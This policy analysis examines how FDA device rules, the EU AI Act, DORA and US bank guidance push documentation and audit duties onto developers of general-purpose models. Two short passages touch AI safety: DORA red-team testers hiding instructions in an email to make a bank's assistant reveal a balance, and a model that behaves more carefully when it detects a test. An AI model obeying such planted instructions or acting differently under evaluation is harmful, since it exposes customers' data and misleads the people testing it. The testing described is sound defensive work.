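In Question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should handle changes that the developer initiates. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency's options for modified devices in general range from requiring a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

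The most direct answer is for the maker to keep the tests from its original application and run them again after a change, or at regular intervals in case there has been one. In a consultation document from October 2024, Innolitics proposed running them every night to detect any changes a cloud provider makes to a model without notice.

A hypothetical example shows how much testing this takes. Suppose a symptom checker recognises 98% of emergencies before an update and 96% after it, so it now misses twice as many. On a test with 100 emergencies, the old version misses two on average and the new version misses four, but by chance the new version will still miss two or fewer about 23% of the time. With 1,000 emergencies, the averages are 20 and 40, and the chance of the new version missing 20 or fewer is below one in a thousand.

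Someone also has to mark a thousand conversations. Using another language model lowers the cost, and the FDA leaves that option open. Innolitics says the marker must be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. That would presumably rule out another model from the same developer. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If the maker sets the threshold so that an unchanged model fails 5% of the time, nightly tests will produce about 18 false alarms a year.

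Device makers can re-test a model without the developer's cooperation, so re-testing puts little pressure on the developer. But a nightly test finds a bad update only after patients have used it for some hours. To prevent that, the maker needs advance notice or a pinned version, which only the developer or the cloud platform can provide. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate both now, before the FDA has decided anything. Of the demands that device rules create, this one is the most likely to reach a developer, because testing cannot replace advance notice or a pinned version.

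### Planning for changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get some future changes authorised together with the device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks they could introduce. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application, as long as they stay within the plan. The idea goes back to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

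These plans suit a company that trains its own model. It can commit, for instance, to retraining on scans from new hospitals every six months and releasing the result only if accuracy does not fall. A company that rents a general-purpose model does not know what the next version will contain. It can plan to adopt that version if the device passes specified tests, but the FDA would then have to accept a change that nobody at the company can describe. Hall Render sees this as a basic tension, because the plans are for changes that a maker can define beforehand.

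Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that under the FDA's quality rules a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative AI device may drift without any distinct change. She thinks that change control plans could help but that the FDA may also have to update the quality rules. She also criticises the paper for not covering an earlier step, how a maker should write the design requirements from which its pass marks would come.

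Timing could cause more trouble than either. If a model update required a new 510(k), the FDA would aim to decide within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If the developer gave 60 days' notice before retiring the old version, the maker would have no authorised model for at least a month. It would then have to take the product off the market or switch to a developer that keeps versions available for longer. This comes close to the condition in Laufer and colleagues' game under which a duty on the buyer changes the supplier's behaviour. A strict rule on updates could therefore influence developers more than any request for documents, though most of that pressure would disappear if the rule let makers re-test and file the results internally.

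The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange because a study before launch covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. Lenz is doubtful because the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. If the exchange happened, device makers would have less need for a model's history and more need for prompt notice of changes. The law firm Katten expects that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own software.

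### UpDoc and the fixed protocol

UpDoc's diabetes app shows how much a maker can do through design. A locked algorithm, rather than the language model, sets the insulin dose. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared the app through a 510(k) (K253281) on 23 December 2025.

Adjusting insulin is one of the FDA's examples of a high-risk function. UpDoc gave this function to software that its engineers can inspect step by step. The same blood sugar readings always produce the same dose, so the company can test the calculation thoroughly and prove that it follows the doctor's plan without relying on information about how a developer trained a language model.

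The language model can still do harm. If a patient says "one hundred and forty" and the model records 240, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. But the device maker can reduce much of this risk itself, for example by having the app read the number back to the patient and reject implausible values. It can also measure how often the model records numbers incorrectly. When the developer updates the model, the maker has to re-test how the app handles conversations, but the dose calculation doesn't change.

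A 510(k) encourages this kind of design because the maker needs an existing device for comparison, which is easier to find for a dose calculator than for software that gives open-ended advice.

The approach works where doctors already follow a written protocol, as they do for adjusting insulin. No such protocol covers everything a patient might type into a symptom checker. Its maker could add a fixed rule that sends anyone who mentions chest discomfort to hospital, but the FDA also counts unnecessary referrals as harm. The maker therefore has to rely on the model to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. This means pressure on developers will come mainly from makers of open-ended products, and the FDA has cleared very few of those. As long as fixed protocols offer an easier route to market, device makers have reason to choose them over a dispute with a developer about documents.

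### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 submissions, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Device makers have mostly wanted the FDA to rely on its existing powers and rules. AdvaMed, their main US trade association, took that position on generative AI in January 2025 comments summarised by RAPS. It also opposed giving outside laboratories a role in checking these products, arguing that they might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a device. In a later consultation on how AI devices perform after sale, AdvaMed argued against universal monitoring requirements and pointed to existing quality rules, MedTech Dive reported. If the FDA follows this advice,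 the purchasing clause will remain the main reason device makers approach developers.

Vaidya reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be accountable for these devices. A rule that applied only to device makers could largely meet that demand. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on the last day, according to AHA News. In a statement, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. The American College of Radiology had already disagreed with AdvaMed in the January 2025 comments and argued that the FDA's review routes needed updating.

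The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, has model developers, device makers and health systems among its members, and says it drew on feedback from all three groups. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports a risk grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead manufacturers to design around the boundaries rather than around the risk. It also wants the FDA to drop the term "competency" and test whether a device performs defined tasks safely.

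That last request could matter for developers. Innolitics notes that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would replace separate tests for each device with a common set. Developers already compete on public tests of mathematics and coding, so a well-known FDA benchmark might lead them to improve the shared model's medical performance without any device maker asking. Tests tied to each device's tasks would give them no common target. However, a shared benchmark would also encourage developers to train for the test itself, and a model could score well while remaining overconfident in situations the test did not cover. The Chamber's preference would produce better evidence about each device, but it would probably weaken one of the few ways the FDA could influence the shared model.

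### A documentation duty for health records

Another US health rule came closer to requiring documents about models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies electronic health record systems, finalized its HTI-1 rule in December 2023. From January 2025, companies with certified record systems had to let hospitals see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's intended use, the data behind it, how its developer had tested it for accuracy and fairness, and how often the developer would update it.

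The duty also covered other companies' tools if the health-record company supplied them as part of its own system. A health-record company that added a summarising or prediction tool containing a licensed language model therefore had a reason to ask about that model. Hospitals would have seen the answers, whereas only FDA reviewers would see the contents of a master file.

In December 2025, less than a year after the source attribute requirement took effect, the same office proposed removing it as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. Because the rule may not last, a model developer has little reason to set up a standing process for such requests and can instead answer health record companies one at a time.

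### Europe and Britain

European and British device regulators also judge the finished product and hold its manufacturer responsible. In practice, manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic follow the software standard IEC 62304, which has a category called "software of unknown provenance" for components that were not developed for use in a medical device. The manufacturer has to specify what it needs such a component to do, record the exact version it uses, review the supplier's published list of faults, and plan for updates.

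A rented general-purpose model fits this category, though awkwardly. The manufacturer can specify and test what it needs, but recording the version works only if the developer gives each version a fixed name and doesn't change the model behind it. A conventional software supplier may publish a list of known bugs, but a language model's failures depend on the wording of each request, so no developer can list them all. The standard has the manufacturer compensate for what it doesn't know about a component, without depending on the supplier's help. UpDoc's design takes the same approach.

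EU law gives device inspectors broader powers. Notified bodies, the private organisations that certify most medical devices above the lowest risk class, can audit a manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate, including without warning. The rule was written for physical components and contract factories, but its wording is general enough to cover software. To apply it to a rented model, the manufacturer would need a contract requiring the model's developer to admit inspectors. A small device maker is unlikely to get such a contract from a large developer. If a notified body finds the evidence insufficient, it can refuse to certify the device, but it has no power to certify or reject the model.

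The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model which a company adapts or directs towards a medical purpose probably does. The developer can therefore stay outside device law by leaving the medical claims to its customers. The same is largely true under EU device law, although the EU's AI Act separately requires the developer to give some information to companies that build on its model.

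## The EU duty to share information along the supply chain

The US FDA can invite a model developer to file documents about its model, but no rule requires the developer to do so. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, gives companies that build on AI models a legal claim to information from their suppliers. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers to document their models for these companies. Article 25 will also require a written agreement between customer and supplier, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices, and not before December 2027.

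The Act calls both companies "providers". The developer provides a model, and the device maker provides an AI system that contains it.

### Documents for every customer

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the general duty. The developer of a general-purpose model must write documentation, keep it current and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must enable these companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to comply with their own duties under the Act.

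The documentation must also cover at least the items listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The first part of the list covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, its acceptable use policy, release date, means of distribution, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence, and how it works with outside hardware and software. The second part covers the tools needed to integrate the model, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the data used to develop it, including the data's type, origin and curation.

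Most of this is what an engineer needs to connect a model to a product. The entry on data is more useful to the maker of a symptom checker, which cannot find out where the data came from by testing its app. But the list leaves out much of what the FDA has suggested for its device master file, including commitments to give notice of updates. Test results are on a separate list for authorities. Developers must record them and provide them on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Because Annex XII is only a minimum, a device maker could argue that it needs those results to understand the model's limitations, but it would first have to persuade the developer.

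Article 53 also mentions only duties under the AI Act, so it is unclear whether a device maker can ask for information that medical device law requires. The European Commission's *Recital 101* refers more broadly to obligations "under this or other regulations". A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty of its own.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part on documentation. Its Model Documentation Form lists the information for customers and authorities and marks who may receive each item. The form mostly compiles what the Act already requires, so the accompanying commitments matter more to a device maker. Signatories publish a contact address for requests. They keep old versions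 of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, which helps a customer that still uses an old version. Signatories also supply any further information a customer needs to understand the model and comply with the Act within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances and subject to trade secrets.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how a downstream company might use the model card or technical dossier it receives to carry out its own risk assessment and then document the whole system.

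A device maker that fine-tunes a rented model usually remains a customer to whom the developer owes information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

### The written agreement

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify in writing the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The agreement must be enough, by the generally acknowledged state of the art, for the maker to comply fully with the AI Act. Because the list includes technical access, the supplier may have to provide more than documents, such as trial runs of a new model version or logs from its servers.

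Device makers will probably need such an agreement most for data. Article 10 of the Act sets quality standards for the data used to develop a high-risk system, but a device maker cannot itself check the data used to train a model it rents. As in the game by Laufer and colleagues, a duty the buyer cannot fulfil alone would pass to the supplier. It is unclear, though, how far Article 10 extends to data that another company used to train a general-purpose model.

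Article 25(4) does not require suppliers of free and open-source components to sign agreements. For example, a programmer who gives away a tool for cleaning medical text does not need an agreement with a device maker that uses it. This exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that releases one under the same licence does need an agreement. Article 53, however, exempts developers of open models from the documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to fall into this category. The developer of a smaller open model may therefore have no general duty to write documentation for customers, but still have to reach an agreement with a device maker that downloaded the model without telling anyone.

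The law firm CMS's *AI Act* describes an earlier draft from the European Parliament that would have made unfair terms void if a supplier imposed them on a start-up or smaller company. One example was a term that let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation was sufficient. The final Article 25 omits this protection, though it lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model contract terms.

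### How the sectors differ after the digital omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. They also changed which industries those duties apply to directly.

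The Act defines two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III lists uses, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I lists product safety laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU has to write matching requirements into each sector's rules.

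| Sector | How the high-risk duties arrive | Written agreement under Article 25(4) | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Directly | Yes | 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) |
| Medical devices that need a notified body | Directly, alongside device law | Yes, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) |
| Machinery | Through machinery law, since the omnibus | Not among the duties to carry over | 2 August 2028 |
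| Aviation | Through aviation law | Not among the duties to carry over | When aviation rules adopt them |
| Road vehicles | Through vehicle law | Not among the duties to carry over | When vehicle rules adopt them |

The third column reflects how the Act is drafted. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the technical requirements on risk management, data, logs and accuracy. The same applies to vehicles. Article 25 is in Section 3, so this obligation doesn't cover it. An aircraft maker may therefore have to prove that a model is accurate and robust without any statutory right to an agreement with the model's developer. EASA, which has begun to propose AI rules for aviation, could still ask for supplier evidence in its own way. Aircraft makers and carmakers can also use Article 53, which applies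 regardless of the customer's industry.

A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system on a rented model can demand an agreement from the model's developer. If the bank buys the finished system from a software company, that company can demand the agreement instead. A bank's wider rights against technology suppliers come from a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal commentary, reports that disagreement over Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April 2026. The final deal moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. Under the omnibus, the Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties, including those in Article 25, because a Section A law already gives equal protection. The case for limiting Article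 25 looks weak for medical devices, because EU device law requires manufacturers to control their suppliers but does not require suppliers to cooperate.

Other amendments strengthened developers' duty to share information. Article 25(4) now names AI models, where the old text referred to tools, services and components. In Article 25(2), lawmakers also spelled out the help that a company owes when a customer turns its general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. This help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not put the system to high-risk use, but suppliers cannot avoid their duty under Article 25(4) this way.

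Authorities will be able to fine companies that break either duty up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For a developer of Anthropic's size, the maximum would be around $2 billion, about three times the yearly revenue from medical device makers in the earlier illustration. A fine that large gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate with device makers, but also a reason to stop serving them if the law allows it.

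### Where the law is vague

The most detailed study of these duties is *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. It relies on hypothetical scenarios because the agreements are not yet compulsory. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the study appears. Microsoft has a direct interest in the study's conclusions because it sells access to other companies' models.

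In Schnurr's simplest scenario, a company builds a high-risk system on Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on an OpenAI model. Read literally, Article 25(4) would require the company to sign one agreement with Microsoft and another with OpenAI. But the company may have no dealings with OpenAI, and OpenAI may not know that the company exists. The literal reading becomes unworkable with AI agents, because an agent may combine several models and call a search engine while it runs. The search company has no way of knowing that it has contributed to a decision about a job applicant, for example.

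Schnurr recommends that information follow existing contracts. The company would contract with Microsoft, which would get the information it needed from OpenAI. A supplier would have a duty under Article 25(4) only if it had a direct contract with the high-risk company for that system. This is practical, but it weakens the claim on model developers, because the Act leaves unclear what a developer owes a cloud platform asking on a customer's behalf. Schnurr acknowledges the gap and asks for official guidance.

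He would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, although Article 25(4) does not mention such exclusions. The exclusion would fail if the supplier had a contract concerning the system and showed by its conduct, such as advertising to hospitals, that it knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. Without that condition, a developer could sell a health package and disclaim medical use in the small print.

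Schnurr decides how much information a supplier should share by tying each request to a specific duty. For risk management, a supplier might describe the risks it has found and what it did about them. For data governance, it might describe quality checks and known gaps. For accuracy and robustness, it might report average performance, what makes performance deteriorate, and how much it varies between settings. Suppliers could decline to share anything the customer does not need for compliance. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the customer could ask for. The maker of a symptom checker could therefore ask for a great deal, because the model produces most of what the patient reads.

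When information is too sensitive to give to a customer, Schnurr suggests that the supplier could show it to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, much as the FDA's master file would allow. He notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, because it requires the supplier to give the information to the customer. The supplier and customer could agree by contract to have a third party check the documents, but sending them to a regulator instead of the customer would need official guidance.

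Throughout his recommendations, Schnurr is concerned that duties meant for high-risk systems could become "de facto general requirements" for suppliers. He worries that suppliers facing vague or excessive demands would refuse to serve fields such as medicine, where AI could do much good. But the deepest form of spillover is a fix that every customer receives, and confining an agreement to one high-risk system makes such a fix less likely. If a developer discovers a fault while answering a hospital supplier, his scheme would not require it to correct the model for anyone else.

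The Commission said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Schnurr reports that downstream companies are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties.

### One request, and the reasons to refuse it

Suppose that in 2029 a company sells a symptom checker built on a general-purpose model, and that the EU treats the app as a medical device that needs a notified body's certificate. In tests, the app sometimes fails to account for chest pain that the patient mentioned at the start of a long conversation. The company asks the model's developer to share its test results on long conversations and to warn the company before any update that might change them.

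The company begins with Article 53. The Annex XII documents contain neither item it needs, so it sends a further request to the developer's contact address. If the developer has signed the code of practice, it has 14 days to supply what the company needs. The developer may reply that the company can run such tests itself, or that the results are a trade secret.

The company then cites Article 25(4) and points out that a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and that its maker must monitor it after sale. The developer could respond in several ways.

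| Developer's reason for refusing | Basis | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Its terms forbid high-risk uses | Express exit in Article 25(2) for finished AI systems, none in Article 25(4) | Uncertain, and weak if it markets the model for health care |
| The company's contract is with a cloud platform | Schnurr's reading of the law | Open until guidance or a court settles it |
| The company does not need the information | The word "necessary" in Article 25(4) | Good against a request for everything, poor against this one |
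| Nobody has an accepted way to measure it | The reference to the state of the art | Poor for long conversations, which developers already test |
| The results are a trade secret | Article 53 protects secrets, but for Article 25(4) the protection is only in a recital | Supports a confidentiality agreement better than silence |

If the developer still refuses, a national authority could fine it. An authority reviewing the symptom checker could also have the AI Office demand the model's documentation. Neither step would get the app certified sooner. The company might instead end each conversation after twenty messages, or have fixed code repeat the first symptom to the model at every turn. As with UpDoc's dose calculator, the model would stay the same, and it would still have the same forgetting problem in other companies' products.

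The developer would resist more if the device maker asked about alignment, for example whether the model takes more care when a conversation looks like a test. This fits Schnurr's category of performance that varies between settings, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. The developer could therefore fairly say that the request goes beyond the state of the art, which makes Article 25(4) weakest for the properties that are hardest for a device maker to examine alone.

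### Direct regulation or a customer's request?

A developer may have written a document about its model for a European device maker because Article 53 requires one for all customers, or because device makers needed it for their own regulator. Only the second case is spillover. An agreement under Article 25(4) is an intermediate case, because the law binds the developer, but only once a customer builds something high-risk.

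Dates help separate the causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 53* gives 2 August 2025 as the day the documentation duty began. Developers have until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before then. If a developer documents its new models thoroughly but leaves the old ones until the deadline, Article 53 is the likely cause, because device makers need documents for old models as much as for new ones. Documents from before 2025, such as the system card OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, need another explanation because neither duty existed then.

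A document's contents are better evidence of why it was written. One that follows Annex XII item by item was probably written to comply with it. Results for patients over 75, or a fault list arranged to suit medical software standards, would suggest that the developer included them for device makers, since no general duty requires them. A contract clause citing a sector rule would be stronger evidence, though such contracts are usually private. Published transparency scores mostly measure what developers disclose publicly, so they would not capture this evidence.

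Comparing developers could also help separate the effect of sector demand from that of Article 53(1)(b). The article does not bind the makers of smaller open models, but device makers that use those models face the same regulators as other device makers. If the developer of a smaller open model began to supply medical test results after device makers asked for them, Article 53(1)(b) could not be the reason. A second comparison is between developers with many regulated customers and developers with few. If both groups publish the same documents at the same time, sector demand has probably added little.

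From August 2028, comparing sectors will help test whether a right to a written agreement changes what developers share. Medical device makers will have that right, while aircraft makers and carmakers will have to rely on Article 53 and their own bargaining power. If developers give all of them similar access and notice, the written agreement is not the reason they get it. If only device makers get it, the sector's need alone was probably not enough. The best evidence would be developers' records of who asked for what, which rule they cited and what they received. The code of practice gives customers an address for these requests, but it does not require developers to publish how they answer.

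## Finance: audit rights and supervisors' access to suppliers

A bank that rents computing power from Amazon, much like a device maker that rents a model, answers to a regulator for a system that a larger company runs. European supervisors began working on this problem more than a decade ago and got results, so their dealings with cloud companies are the closest precedent for what banks might get from model developers.

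### How banks got audit rights from cloud companies

Cloud companies at first preferred to give every customer the same evidence, usually a certificate or a report from an outside auditor, because one data centre serves thousands of customers and frequent inspections would endanger security. But supervisors who could inspect a bank's own computer room wanted to keep that access when the bank moved its systems to the cloud. The Dutch central bank agreed on inspection rights with Microsoft and Amazon in the early 2010s.

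The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, issued recommendations on cloud services in 2017 and wider outsourcing guidelines in 2019. When a bank outsourced a critical or important function, its contract had to give the bank, its auditors and its supervisor full access to the supplier's premises, systems and data, with an unrestricted right to inspect them. The bank also needed a workable plan for leaving the supplier.

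Microsoft, Google and Amazon all wrote special terms for financial customers. Microsoft's amendment lets a customer's regulator examine Microsoft's services directly, including by visiting sites and interviewing staff. Google published tables that match its contract to the European Banking Authority's guidelines paragraph by paragraph. Amazon offers regulated financial firms an addendum to its standard agreement.

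These contract terms are clear spillover, because they follow the supervisors' wording and give banking supervisors access. They are also a sector edition, in the form of a contract package. A retailer whose website runs on the same servers gets no right to inspect them, but it may still get some of the benefit. If a bank's auditors find that a cloud company is slow to cancel its departing employees' passwords, the company will probably fix this for all its customers, because it manages staff passwords in one place.

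Exit rights spread further, but other customers got them when lawmakers regulated the suppliers directly, and there is little sign that banks' contracts were the cause. Banks had exit rights for years while other customers still paid fees to move their data elsewhere. Google dropped those fees for departing customers in January 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft followed within about two months. By then the EU had adopted the Data Act, a general law that makes cloud companies let customers switch and phases out the charges for doing so, and the British competition authority was investigating the fees.

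### Pooled audits

Audit rights are expensive to use because a bank has to send people who understand a system far larger than its own, and the supplier has to host them. The EBA therefore allowed banks to audit a supplier jointly. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started a group for joint audits in 2017. It became the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, whose members include European banks and insurers, and it has audited Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

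The members lend auditors to a joint team and agree on what to examine. The team works from a published catalogue of security controls, reads the supplier's documents, interviews its staff and visits its sites. Each member receives the findings but has to decide for itself what they mean for its use of the service.

Model developers would have the same reason to prefer one joint audit to hundreds of separate ones. But banks that audit together agree most easily on questions that matter to all of them, such as those about passwords and backups. Only some banks use a model to talk to borrowers who have fallen behind on a loan, so a joint audit is less likely to cover how the model treats those borrowers.

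### DORA and the rented model

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turned much of this guidance into binding EU law. It covers insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies as well as banks. It also covers digital services provided on a continuing basis, a definition that fits a model rented through an API.

If the model supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and allow the bank a transition period if it leaves. Where an inspection would affect other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The duty is on the bank, but a bank cannot lawfully use a model for such a function on weaker terms, so a developer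 that refuses the required terms risks losing that business across the EU. This comes close to the situation in which Laufer and colleagues' game predicts that a duty on the buyer will change the supplier's behaviour.

Two common arrangements make it harder for the bank to audit the developer. In the first, the bank rents the model through a cloud platform. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the model runs in accounts that Amazon controls and the developer cannot enter. The bank can audit how Amazon stores the bank's data and restricts access to the model, but not how the developer trained the model. DORA's detailed rules extend audit rights to subcontractors that support a critical function, but a developer could argue that it has only supplied software and plays no part in running the service.

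In the second case, the bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines. It can inspect the model's internal workings, but it receives no continuing service from the developer and so has no obvious right under DORA to audit the developer.

DORA also requires the most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. Specialists attack the firm's live systems as a criminal would, and the firm must include suppliers that support the functions under test. If a bank's AI assistant can look up accounts, the testers might hide instructions in an email to see whether the model obeys them and reveals a customer's balance. These attacks are the closest DORA comes to testing how a model behaves. They measure resistance to manipulation, which matters in every use of the model, but the bank might respond to a failure by removing the assistant's access to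 accounts, which would leave the model unchanged.

### The American guidance on model risk

US regulators started from a different danger, that a bank would lose money by trusting a faulty calculation. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of models, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It defined a model as any quantitative method that turned data into an estimate, such as the share of borrowers likely to default.

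The guidance also covered the many such models that banks buy. The agencies advised banks to require evidence from the vendor about the model's components, design and intended use. Vendors were to supply test results and explain the model's limitations and assumptions. The agencies also wanted banks to expect vendors to keep monitoring the model and disclose the results to customers. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the outputs. The bank was also to have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

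Much of SR 11-7's passage on vendors resembles what the FDA suggested fifteen years later for its device master file. A bank could show a vendor the passage and explain what the bank's examiner would ask for. SR 11-7 was only guidance, but examiners used it when they reviewed banks, and it gave every vendor roughly the same list of requests.

The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should instead guide how it controls these systems.

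The guidance excludes general-purpose language models, but not always the systems around them. For example, a bank might use a language model to read an applicant's payslips and pass the figures to a statistical model that estimates the chance of default. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model. A validator should still ask where the figures come from, because data quality is part of the review, but has no specific guidance on checking the language model that produced them.

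Three other features limit how much the guidance could help banks get information from suppliers. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the great majority of US banks are smaller than that. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The section on vendor models also sets lower expectations for vendors than the 2011 text did.

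That section acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind a product. Sound practice still includes understanding the product's "conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance", and checking over time whether it remains accurate. But the agencies no longer list what a bank should require from the vendor. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell includes "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main changes. This eases the burden on banks, but when a supplier is reluctant to share information, a bank's negotiator can no longer cite the agencies' list of what it should provide.

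The agencies promised to return to generative AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

### What remains: managing the supplier

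Under guidance that the banking agencies issued in June 2023, a US bank that rents a language model should still investigate the supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms and monitor the supplier afterwards. The guidance lists many matters to consider, including the right to audit and regulators' access to records.

Banks report that these lists work as a bargaining tool. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report by several trade groups on third-party risk management, describes a discussion among banks, technology companies and former regulators. Participants said that citing specific passages helped them push back when suppliers, including AI companies, resisted reasonable requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that a sector rule reaches AI suppliers, but it does not show what the suppliers then conceded. The trade groups also have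 an interest in persuading regulators to shift more of the burden to suppliers.

The same report says banks have little bargaining power: they depend on a handful of cloud companies and a small group of model developers, and "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". That may be too strong for models, since several developers compete and switching between them is often easier than moving a bank's core records. Still, losing one bank would matter little to a large developer.

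On 11 September 2026 the banking agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management with a text that may be weaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new text omits the lists of factors for contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. It also allows for cases where a young technology company won't permit site visits or share certain information, and a bank may decide that other factors make up for this. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December, so the 2023 lists remain in place for now.

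Some banks at the roundtable had feared such a change. They pointed to the rewritten model risk guidance and warned that vaguer text on suppliers would make it harder to press them for disclosure. Banks want examiners to treat the guidance flexibly but suppliers to treat it as a firm requirement, and a detailed, non-binding list serves both aims.

The proposal would leave banks liable for what suppliers do on their behalf, but this puts limited pressure on suppliers because a bank can often satisfy its examiner without their help. It can record that the developer refused to share test results, add its own controls and accept the remaining risk. The Consumer Bankers Association report calls for regulators to confirm this option and prefers "circuit breakers", which let a bank notice that a service is failing, isolate it and switch to another supplier or to manual work. These would protect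 customers from a sudden failure but would do less about a model that gives slightly misleading answers for months, since there may be no clear failure to trigger them.

Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners are now less likely to fault a bank for missing documentation about a supplier's model unless the gap could cause the bank a serious financial loss.

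The trade groups also want a bank's duty to stop at the companies it has contracts with. If a bank buys fraud-detection software built on a rented model, the model's developer is the supplier's supplier, or a "fourth party". The bank would check that the software company manages its own suppliers well, and the software company would have to question the developer. This can work, but each extra contract makes a request more likely to fail, and a small software company has even less bargaining power than a bank.

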